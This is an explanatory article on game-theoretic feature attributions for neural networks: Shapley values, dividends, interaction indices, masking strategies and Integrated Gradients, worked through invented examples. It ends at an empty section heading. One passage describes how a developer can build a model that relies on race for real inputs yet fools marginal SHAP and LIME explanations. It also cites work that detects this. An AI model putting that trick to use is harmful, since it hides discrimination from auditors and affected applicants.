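# Explaining Neural Network Predictions with Feature Attributions, Interaction Indices and Concepts

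## Treating a prediction as a game among parts of the input

A feature-based explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model in terms of parts of the input, called features. These may be the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. If a neural network scores a product review as negative, the explanation assigns numbers to the words, or combinations of words, that lowered the score.

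These numbers can't be read directly from a network's weights, because the layers mix the features together, and by the last layer no separate quantity belongs to the word "not". But anyone who can run the network can hide some of the words and measure how the output changes. Doing this for every selection of words gives a table of outputs. The mathematics for analysing such a table already existed in cooperative game theory, the study of how a group that produces something together can divide the proceeds. Researchers use it to score individual features, to score small groups of features, or to produce a list of fine-grained "concepts", a word with two quite different meanings in this field.

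### The table of masked scores

The game is defined for one input and a network that returns a single number for it. A classifier returns several probabilities, so the analyst has to choose one score. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the log-odds of the correct class. The analyst then keeps a set S of features and masks the others, replacing each with a stand-in value so that the network no longer receives its information. The network's output on this altered input is v(S). The features are the players of the game, S is a coalition, and v, which returns a number for every possible coalition, is the value function.

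Take the phrase "not very good" and an invented network that scores sentiment, with positive numbers for praise:

| Words left unmasked | Coalition S | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | ∅ | 0 |
| not | {n} | −1 |
| very | {v} | 0 |
| good | {g} | 2 |
| not, very | {n, v} | −1 |
| not, good | {n, g} | −2 |
| very, good | {v, g} | 4 |
| not, very, good | {n, v, g} | −1.5 |

(Inside curly brackets the letters n, v and g stand for the three words. Elsewhere v is the value function and n the number of features.)

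The numbers roughly match how these words work in English. "Very" expresses no sentiment by itself but doubles the praise in "good", "not" reverses that praise, and "not very good" is slightly milder than "not good".

Three words form 2³ = 8 coalitions, which require eight model calls (a model call is one run of the network on one masked input). Each additional feature doubles the number of calls. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) filled in complete tables for test games of up to 16 players in *shapiq*, a software package for these computations. A table for 16 players takes 65,536 calls.

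Economists would call the table a cooperative game, in which v(S) is the amount that the members of S can earn without anyone else. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked what a player can reasonably expect from taking part in such a game (Dehez, 2015, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*). His answer was one number per player, now known as the Shapley value. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

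Some of the assumptions from economics no longer hold when the players are words. Dehez assumes throughout that two separate coalitions are worth at least as much together as they are apart. "Not" and "good" break that rule, since their separate scores add up to 1 and their joint score is −2. Economists also set the worth of the empty coalition to zero by convention, whereas a network may return something else for a fully masked input. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the baseline output from every entry. The algebra still applies, because it needs only one real number per coalition. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, develop it for set functions in general, without assuming that coalitions gain by joining.

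The best-known application of this theory in machine learning is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They observed that six existing explanation methods belonged to one class, in which the explanation is a sum of one term per feature, and that results from game theory imply a unique solution for the class.

### Dividends

Entries in the table overlap. The score of 4 for "very good" includes the 2 that "good" earns alone. A coalition's dividend is what it adds as a whole, after subtracting everything that the smaller coalitions inside it already account for. Dehez dates the idea to a 1959 paper by John Harsanyi, but machine-learning papers usually cite the later version in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963). The name comes from the idea of a coalition distributing its surplus,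 or its loss, among its members. Other authors call the same quantity a Möbius coefficient or an AND effect.

For a pair, with v(∅) = 0, the dividend is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). The general formula is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of features in S, also called the order of the interaction. The score of S itself enters with a plus sign. The scores of sets one feature smaller enter with a minus sign, those two smaller with a plus again, and so on, because each round of subtraction removes some overlaps twice and the next round has to put them back. For the example:

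| Coalition S | Calculation | Dividend I(S) | Sum of all dividends inside S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {n} | −1 − 0 | −1 | −1 |
| {v} | 0 − 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {g} | 2 − 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {n, v} | −1 − (−1) − 0 | 0 | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 |
| {n, g} | −2 − (−1) − 2 | −3 | −1 + 2 − 3 = −2 |
| {v, g} | 4 − 0 − 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 |
| {n, v, g} | −1.5 − (−1 − 2 + 4) + (−1 + 0 + 2) | −1.5 | −1 + 0 + 2 + 0 − 3 + 2 − 1.5 = −1.5 |

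The last column reproduces every v(S) in the first table. This is the inversion formula, v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} I(T), which holds for any game with v(∅) = 0. If the fully masked output is not zero, it enters the sum as the dividend of the empty set. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the dividends are the only numbers that satisfy the formula.

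The list separates effects that the scores combine. "Very" has a dividend of 0 alone and 0 with "not", so it affects the score only in coalitions that contain "good". The dividend of −3 for "not" and "good" is the negation. The two words would score 1 if their effects simply added up, but together they score −2. The dividends of the single words and pairs add up to 0, a neutral score, so the three-word dividend of −1.5 in the last row is what makes the full phrase negative. It cancels most of the bonus of 2 that "very" adds to "good".

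Dividends also give a feature's marginal contribution to a coalition, which is the change in score when the feature joins. Adding "very" to "not good" raises the score by 0.5, from −2 to −1.5, and the four dividends that contain "very" are 0, 0, 2 and −1.5, which sum to 0.5. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the general rule that a feature's marginal contribution is the sum of the dividends of all sets made up of that feature and zero or more members of the coalition.

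A dividend describes its features with all other features masked. "Very" and "good" interact with strength 2 when "not" is absent, but when "not" is present, the same comparison gives −1.5 − (−1) − (−2) + (−1) = 0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues treat these as two separate measures, one taken with all remaining features absent and the other with them present. Both are valid, so anyone who wants a single number for the pair has to decide how much weight to give each context.

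We learn little about the network from the exact reconstruction, because the formula would reconstruct a table of random numbers just as exactly. It converts eight numbers into eight dividends, counting the zero for the empty set. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raise this doubt about a line of work that Zhang's own group started. They note that the dividend might be only a mathematical transformation that makes the sum come out right. They therefore look for properties that the algebra does not guarantee, such as whether only a few dividends are large and whether the same ones recur on other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task.

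### Sharing out the dividends

The seven dividends of three features fit in a small table, but sixteen features have 65,535, which is too many to read. The Shapley value and the interaction indices both distribute these dividends over a shorter list, and differ only in how they divide them.

The shortest list has one score per feature. The Shapley value produces it by splitting every dividend equally among the features involved, so "not" and "good" each get −1.5 of their joint −3. Other methods also produce one score per feature. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and when that model is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains. One score per word is easy to read and plot, but it cannot show that "very" adds 2 to "good" and only 0.5 to "not good".

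In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) criticized values in general because a player's average contribution does not show why it is large or whom the player works well with. Murofushi and Soneda had already introduced an interaction index for pairs in decision theory, and Grabisch had extended it to groups of any size. The 1999 paper supplied axioms for the index, as Shapley had done for his value. Five years later, well before SHAP, Keinan and colleagues cited Grabisch and Roubens in a paper on fair attribution in artificial and biological networks.

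An interaction index gives a score to each group of features, in machine learning usually only up to a chosen group size, called the order. Muschalik and colleagues describe the main family of such indices, which all equal the Shapley value at order 1 and the full list of dividends at order n. In between, a higher order gives more detail but a longer list. The indices differ at these orders in how they handle the dividends of groups too large to be listed. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show how much they can differ on a model with three binary inputs that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If any one input is replaced with a coin flip, the expected output is 1/2, whatever the other two are. So every single input and every pair has a dividend of zero, and the triple has one of size 1/2. Some indices give each pair a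 score of zero, but others, including the Shapley interaction index, give it 1/4 or −1/4, although no pair has an effect on its own. The paper presents this as an exact failure on one small model and does not claim it for all data.

One can also report the largest dividends directly, without sharing them among the features. This is one of the two meanings of "fine-grained concept". Ren and colleagues call a set of features that makes a sizeable joint contribution an interactive concept. In their example, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together push the output towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of the three removes the effect. The cutoff for "sizeable" is a convention. Li and Zhang keep every set whose dividend exceeds 5% of the largest one on that input. For "not very good" the cutoff would be 0.15, and five of the seven coalitions exceed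 it. Later work adds OR effects, which are added to the score when at least one feature of a set is present.

In the other, older sense, a concept is something inside the network that corresponds to a recognisable idea. Researchers look for these internal concepts in the activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the output. An internal concept may be a filter in an image network that responds to a visual pattern, a cluster of activations, or a direction in the space of activations. It may also be a latent of a sparse autoencoder, which is one of many mostly inactive units that a second network learns in order to re-express the activations.

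Interactive concepts and internal concepts are easy to confuse, and Ren and colleagues distinguish them in a footnote. An interactive concept such as {not, good} has an exact value, −3, for one particular input, and computing it requires only model calls. This value does not show where in the network the negation happens, or whether any single component handles it. An internal concept can recur across thousands of sentences, but somebody has to decide what it stands for, and its activity on a given phrase does not by itself show how much it changed the score.

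The players can also be components inside the model, because the formulas don't require them to be words. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text, and Aghilar and colleagues also treated ten of them from the language model GPT-2 as players. They evaluated every coalition of the ten, and the results distinguished heads that can substitute for each other from heads that depend on each other.

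## Choosing the features, the output score and the masking

The table for "not very good" is based on the assumptions that the features are words, that the sentiment score is the number to explain, and that there is some way to run the network without the word "not". The formulas don't specify any of these. A different choice of features, score or masking method gives a different table, and therefore different dividends and Shapley values.

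### Features and groups of features

A feature should be something the analyst can remove without distorting the rest of the input. Language models read tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and removing a single token often distorts what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows written as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". If the analyst masks only the "5", the model may read an age of 0, and the output then reflects an absurd age instead of the importance of the real one. *TabSHAP* therefore masks each column name together with its value.

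Some of the input can be left unmasked in every coalition. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) study vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their features are the tokens of the question and blocks of the image, while the instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" is always present. They group the image into blocks to keep the game balanced between image and text. When they varied the number of blocks from 12 to about 71, the ranking of samples by overall bias score hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991). This suggests that the choice of blocks has little effect on how samples compare on a total score, but it is weaker evidence about the score of any one block.

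Merging two features also changes the scores of the others. The Shapley values of "not", "very" and "good" are −3, 0.5 and 1. If "very good" counts as one feature, "not" has a dividend of −1, "very good" has 4, and the pair has −1.5 − (−1) − 4 = −4.5. The two features share the pair's dividend equally, so "not" now scores −3.25 instead of −3. Its score changes because merging removes the orders in the Shapley average that add "not" between "very" and "good", where it lowers the output score by only 2.5 on average.

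The Owen value keeps the groups but still scores their members. It averages a feature's marginal contribution over the orders in which each group enters as a block. For a feature i in group G, with K groups in all,

φ_i = Σ_T Σ_S [v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S)] / [K · C(K−1, t) · |G| · C(|G|−1, |S|)],

where T is a union of t other groups, S is a set of other members of G, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For "very", grouped with "good", the four marginal contributions are 0, 2, 0 and 0.5, so its Owen value is 0.625. "Good" gets 1.125. Together they have the 1.75 that the merged feature would receive.

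Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, apply this to nested groups in images, such as a car, its parts and their pixels. Masking one pixel may change nothing while its neighbours are visible, so they want to guarantee a score of zero only when masking the whole group has no effect. The scores therefore depend on how the image is segmented. They argue that rectangular grids, which the official SHAP software uses, and standard clusters of similar pixels both tend to cut through objects or merge unrelated regions. Their own hierarchy starts from the edges in the image and produced more precise attributions in their tests. Credit that spills over an object's outline can indicate bad segments, but the network may actually be using the background.

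### The output score

A classifier computes an unbounded number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The analyst can explain the logit, the probability, or the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class. In a two-class network with a single logit, the logit and the log odds are the same. With more classes they differ, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An explanation of the logit can therefore give a feature credit for raising it even if the feature doesn't make the class more likely.

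Log odds suit additive explanations because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Take an invented spam filter in which the words "claim" and "prize" each multiply the odds of spam by 9, whether or not the other word is present:

| Words present | Odds of spam | Probability | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 1 to 81 | 0.012 | −2 log 9 |
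| "claim" | 1 to 9 | 0.1 | −log 9 |
| "prize" | 1 to 9 | 0.1 | −log 9 |
| both | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The pair's dividend in probability is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.012 = 0.312, which is 64% of the rise from 0.012 to 0.5. Its dividend in log odds is 0 + log 9 + log 9 − 2 log 9 = 0. The interaction in probability therefore comes entirely from the curve that converts log odds into probabilities.

The same curve can also hide an interaction. If the scores for "not very good" are log odds of praise, adding "very" to "good" raises the score from 2 to 4, and the pair's dividend is 2. On the probability scale, the score rises from 0.88 to 0.98, so the pair's dividend is only 0.10.

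One drawback of log odds is that they magnify differences near certainty. A move from 0.999 to 0.9999 is about as large in log odds as one from 0.5 to 0.91. Someone who cares about a decision at a fixed cutoff may prefer to explain the probability or the decision itself. However, Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the top feature, and even the sign of a feature's score, can change depending on whether the probability, log odds or yes-or-no decision of the same model is explained.

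Even with only one feature, its score can change sign when the output is measured as a probability instead of log odds. Suppose the log odds are 0 for the input being explained, 10 for a fifth of the data and −1 for the rest, and masking the feature means averaging the output over the data. The masked log odds are 1.2, so the feature scores −1.2. The input's probability is 0.5 and the masked probability is about 0.415, so on the probability scale the feature scores about +0.085.

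Models that write free text don't return a single number, so the analyst has to construct one. *llmSHAP* (2025) mentions two options, the sentiment of the answer and its similarity to the answer the full prompt produces. Similarity can show that the answer changed but not in which direction. *llmSHAP* also warns that some Shapley axioms can fail when the model samples its answers at random. For example, two features with identical roles may get different scores because the sampled answers differed.

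Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues choose a score to fit their question, which is whether a model answers from habit instead of from the image. They first record the model's answer probabilities with the image removed, p_text. Their value function is

v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and p_S is the answer distribution with the features in S unmasked. A positive value means that the features in S pull the answer towards the one the model would give without looking. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer, and for the same reason a high score doesn't mean that the answer is wrong.

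### Four ways to mask a feature

Most networks have no input that means "unknown", so something has to take the place of a masked feature. There are four main ways to define the result. Below, f is the network, x the input, S the kept features, M the masked ones, X a random input from the data and E an average:

| Masking | Value function | What stands in for the masked features |
| --- | --- | --- |
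| Baseline | v(S) = f(x_S, b_M) | fixed values b, such as zeros, averages or a padding token |
| Marginal | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_M)] | values from randomly drawn inputs |
| Conditional | v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | values from inputs that share the kept features |
| Causal | v(S) = E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)] | whatever would follow if someone set the kept features to these values |

Using a baseline takes only one model call per coalition, but the scores depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0), the second feature gets the full score of 1, because the first no longer differs from its baseline. Zero is a common default, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that it can give odd results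 where zero has no natural meaning. The dependence on the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

Marginal masking averages over many baselines drawn without regard to the kept features, while conditional masking draws replacements that depend on those features. For example, in "not very ___", conditional masking would often put "good" back. If it always did, the score of {not, very} would be −1.5 instead of −1, and adding "good" last would not change the score.

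Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a very small case in which marginal and conditional masking disagree. Two features are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half. The model returns the first and ignores the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1):

| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(∅) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
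| v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1/2 | 1 |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The whole difference comes from v({2}). In the data, the first feature is always 1 when the second is, so conditional masking gives the second feature half the credit even though the model never uses it.

Under causal masking, the scores depend on why the two features agree. If the second causes the first, setting the second to 1 also sets the first to 1, and the scores match the conditional column. If the first causes the second, or something else causes both, setting the second leaves the first at its average of 1/2, and the scores match the marginal column.

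*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shapley values of this causal game, known as do-Shapley values. They require a causal graph of the features that, together with the data, determines the effect of each intervention. The paper proves that this condition only needs to be checked for each feature individually, not for every coalition. But the graph must come from domain knowledge or a further learning step, and a wrong graph will give wrong scores.

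Many papers call marginal masking "interventional", which is confusing because the word has two meanings. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates them. Marginal masking intervenes on the number fed into the model, so entering a higher income on a form doesn't change the applicant's education. Causal Shapley values concern a change to the real-world property that the number represents.

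### True to the model or true to the data

People often justify the Shapley value on the grounds that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this uniqueness holds only once somebody has fixed v, and that researchers had fixed it in many different ways, producing very different Shapley values for the same prediction.

Most of their criticism concerns conditional masking. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features, but conditional masking also gave credit to the other seven. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, keeping any one feature leaves that patient as the only match, so all ten features get the same score whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to make every value unique. Smoothing helps, but then the scores depend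 on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

They also prove a uniqueness theorem for baseline masking, using axioms about the network as well as v. One axiom requires a temperature feature to get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the theorem doesn't determine the baseline, which leaves much of the original freedom in place.

Janzing and colleagues use causal reasoning to reach a similar conclusion about conditional masking. The inputs of a program cause its output, so the effect of one input is what happens to the output when we set that input and let the others vary as they normally do. This gives the marginal formula. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional formula and used the marginal one as an approximation, but by this reasoning the marginal formula is the correct definition.

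Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional scores are right in general. In their first experiment, a model predicts loan defaults, and they reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average values. Choosing features by marginal score lowered the predicted risk much faster than choosing them by conditional score. This follows partly from the definition of the marginal score, which for a linear model is exactly the change in log odds from resetting the feature, but that change is also what an applicant wants to know.

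Their second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model picked a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because those scores also gave credit to informative genes that the model had skipped. A biologist deciding which genes to test next doesn't much care which ones a particular model picked. Chen and colleagues also tried another solution, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

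Attributions that are true to the data can mislead a reader who wants to know about the model. When Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, conditional masking still gave credit to body mass index. Such credit can expose a stand-in for a sensitive feature, but it can also make a model appear to use a feature it never received.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that marginal masking dominates recent work and the most common software, and that SHAP's original authors came to recommend it as well.

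### Unrealistic inputs and hidden bias

Marginal masking combines features from different inputs, and the results may look like nothing in the training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how this can produce wrong explanations, using an experiment with a known answer. Each data point has 20 features that normally agree, but in outliers the first five disagree with the rest. A detector classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. With marginal masking, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional masking failed far less often. Marginal masking did worse because combining inputs broke the agreement between features, which created outliers that the detector flagged.

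A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that relies on race for every real applicant but behaves differently on spliced inputs, which supply most of the evidence for a marginal explanation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes such an attack by Slack and colleagues, in which the explanation gave race no credit although the model relied solely on sensitive features for realistic inputs. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the original experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the hidden bias substantially better.

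Frye and colleagues produced a similar effect by retraining a network that predicts income, with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed. Both results are accurate, because the network no longer responded to the column for sex but its predictions still carried much the same information about sex through other columns. An auditor who looks only at the marginal score would miss that remaining information.

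However, conditional masking needs a good model of the data. Frye and colleagues either train a generative model to fill in the masked features or train a second network to predict v(S) directly. Errors in either model end up in the explanation.

### Learning the baseline

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose to learn baseline values from the network. They start from the observation that a wrong baseline creates spurious dividends. Take f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. With the baseline (2, 3), masking either feature makes the output zero, so the only dividend is w for the pair, and each feature has a Shapley value of w/2. With the baseline (1, 1), the same function has four dividends:

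| Coalition | v(S) | Dividend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 2w | 2w |
| {p} | −2w | −4w |
| {q} | −w | −3w |
| {p, q} | w | 6w |

The Shapley values are now −w and 0. Ren, Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the baseline that gives the fewest large dividends. Checking every coalition would take too long, so they instead penalise the effects of features in small coalitions, where the spurious terms are concentrated.

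To compare maskings, they measured the total strength of the dividends left in partly masked images, relative to the original image and after subtracting the level for white noise. On 20 small colour photographs, where lower scores are better, zeros scored 0.66, averages 0.80, blurring 0.73, conditional masking 0.40 and the learned baseline 0.12. This measure favours the learned baseline because it rewards much the same sparsity that the training aims for. Tests on artificial functions are more independent, and in those the method recovered about 98% of the known baseline values. But those functions were built to have a simple form, which a real network may lack. Choosing a baseline for sparsity also weakens any later argument that the network must be simple because its list of dividends is short.

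### Masking in language and vision models

For images, the traditional mask is a black or grey patch. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes, and that the resulting LIME explanations were indistinguishable from random ones. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so the analyst can avoid this problem by dropping the tokens of the masked patches. Convolutional networks need a complete grid, but the analyst can mask an early feature map, the grid of activations from one of the first layers. This keeps black squares away from the first filters, though later layers still receive an unusual pattern. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead corrects the model's outputs by calibration, which takes less computation. It doesn't claim to remove other kinds of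 bias.

In language models, the analyst can replace a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with that of a padding token or with an average embedding. Another option is attention masking, which stops the rest of the model from reading the token. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared these options on 100 questions about images. They had an unusually good reference point, because a vision-language model can actually run without an image. They masked the whole image in each way and measured how far the answer distribution was from that of the text-only run:

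| Mask | Distance from the text-only answer (KL) |
| --- | --- |
| Attention masking | 0.37 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 |

Attention masking came closest to reproducing the text-only answer, but did not match it exactly. All six masks gave nearly the same ranking of the questions by bias, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 with attention masking. But the average bias score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the mask, so the sizes of scores computed with different masks are not comparable.

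## Dividing a prediction among single features

The most common kind of explanation replaces the eight outputs for "not very good" with three scores, one per word. The many methods that do this differ mostly in how they treat effects that several words produce together.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value of a feature is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can join:

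φ_i = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where N is the set of all n features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. With three words, it is 1/3 when the word joins first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of joining second:

| Word | Joins first | Joins second | Joins last | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
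| not | −1 | −1 after "very", −4 after "good" | −5.5 | −3 |
| very | 0 | 0 after "not", 2 after "good" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| good | 2 | −1 after "not", 4 after "very" | −0.5 | 1 |

The usual argument for this formula is that no other rule satisfies all of the following axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
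- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The dividends make the proof short. Take a game that pays 1 to every coalition containing all of a set T, and 0 to every other coalition. Features outside T never change anything, so the null player axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency these add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|T|. The inversion formula expresses any game with v(∅) = 0 as a sum of such games, each multiplied by the dividend I(T), and linearity then leaves only one possible rule:

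φ_i = Σ_{T∋i} I(T) / |T|.

Averaging over orders gives the same result because, in any order, the dividend of T appears when the last member of T joins, and every member is equally likely to be last.

"Good" has a dividend of 2 alone. It also gets half of the −3 it shares with "not", half of the 2 it shares with "very", and a third of the three-word dividend of −1.5, for a total of 2 − 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1. The −3 is split equally by symmetry because, in the table, masking either "good" or "not" removes the entire effect, although an English speaker might attribute all of it to "not" as the negating word.

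### What one score per word loses

If we read the Shapley values as an additive model, they predict 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for "very good", where the network returns 4. The other rows show how much of this error is due to the Shapley value and how much to adding scores at all:

| Words left unmasked | Network | Sum of Shapley values | Closest additive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
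| not | −1 | −3 | −2.25 |
| very | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| good | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| not, very | −1 | −2.5 | −1.625 |
| not, good | −2 | −2 | −1.125 |
| very, good | 4 | 1.5 | 2.375 |
| not, very, good | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The last column comes from a constant plus one coefficient per word, chosen to minimize the total squared error over the eight rows. Even this model predicts only 2.375 for "very good", and it is also wrong for the full phrase.

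The coefficients of this closest model are −2.875 for "not", 0.625 for "very" and 1.125 for "good". They are also the words' Banzhaf values, named after John Banzhaf, who used the same calculation in the 1960s to measure voting power. A feature's Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions to all coalitions of the other features. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every coalition size, so the contribution of "not" to the pair "very" and "good" has as much weight as its contributions to "very" alone and "good" alone combined.

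The Banzhaf values add up to −1.125, not −1.5. Each member of T gets the fraction 1/2^(|T|−1) of the dividend, so two words together get all of their dividend, but three words get only three quarters of theirs. The missing −0.375 is the remaining quarter of the three-word dividend. If ten features acted only as a group, their scores would add up to about 2% of the effect. The Banzhaf value therefore fails efficiency, though it satisfies every other axiom above. It suits a reader who wants the best additive summary of all the masked inputs rather than a full account of the prediction.

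### A gap in the SHAP uniqueness proof

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP with a different list of axioms. "Local accuracy" is another name for efficiency. "Missingness" gives a score of zero to any feature absent from the input. "Consistency" requires that if all of a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another, its score in that model must be at least as large too. They relied on a 1985 theorem by Young, which derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition similar to consistency. They argued that symmetry was redundant because consistency implies it.

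*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows by counterexample that, without symmetry, the other axioms allow many rules. One such rule removes the features in a fixed order and scores each as the prediction before its removal minus the prediction after. If we remove "not", then "very", then "good", the scores are −5.5, 2 and 2. They add up to −1.5, as required, and they satisfy consistency because each score is a single marginal contribution. The opposite order satisfies the same axioms but gives "not" −1, "very" 0 and "good" −0.5. Other valid rules can give "not" any score between −1 and −5.5.

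Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in the SHAP paper can break local accuracy when some features are absent from the input, because its weights still count those features. Correcting the weights and applying symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present restores the uniqueness theorem. Shapley's own theorem never had this gap. The correction shows that treating the features equally is a separate assumption. Someone explaining a sequence of events, for example, might reasonably prefer a fixed order.

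### Integrated Gradients

Masking treats a feature as a switch that is either on or off. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, instead turns up all the features together, from a baseline b to the input x, and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

φ_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes with feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the chain rule, the output changes with α at a rate equal to the sum of (x_i − b_i) ∂f/∂x_i over all features. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(b), so the scores add up to this difference. This property, called completeness, corresponds to efficiency. In practice, a sum over a few dozen points approximates the integral. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all features at a point, so the number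 of passes does not have to grow with the number of features.

The straight line from b to x has a counterpart in game theory. In 1974 Aumann and Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each with little individual influence. If these players arrive in random order, those present at any moment are almost certainly a representative sample of all the players. A player's value is then its marginal contribution to such a sample, averaged over all sample sizes. If we treat each feature as a mass of tiny players, a sample of size α contains the fraction α of every feature and corresponds to the point b + α(x − b).

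To apply this to "not very good", the invented network has to accept words that are partly masked. Let n, v and g be dials that run from 0 (masked) to 1 (unmasked), and let the output be

f = −n + 2g − 3ng + 2vg − 1.5nvg.

With every dial at 0 or 1, this formula reproduces the original table, and Integrated Gradients gives −3, 0.5 and 1, the same as the Shapley value. Replacing −3ng with −3n²g leaves the table unchanged, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the Shapley values don't change either. But Integrated Gradients now gives two thirds of the negation to "not" and one third to "good", so the scores become −3.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The difference comes entirely from half-masked inputs, such as a blend of "not" and a padding token, which no user would type.

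### Gradients, occlusion and local fits

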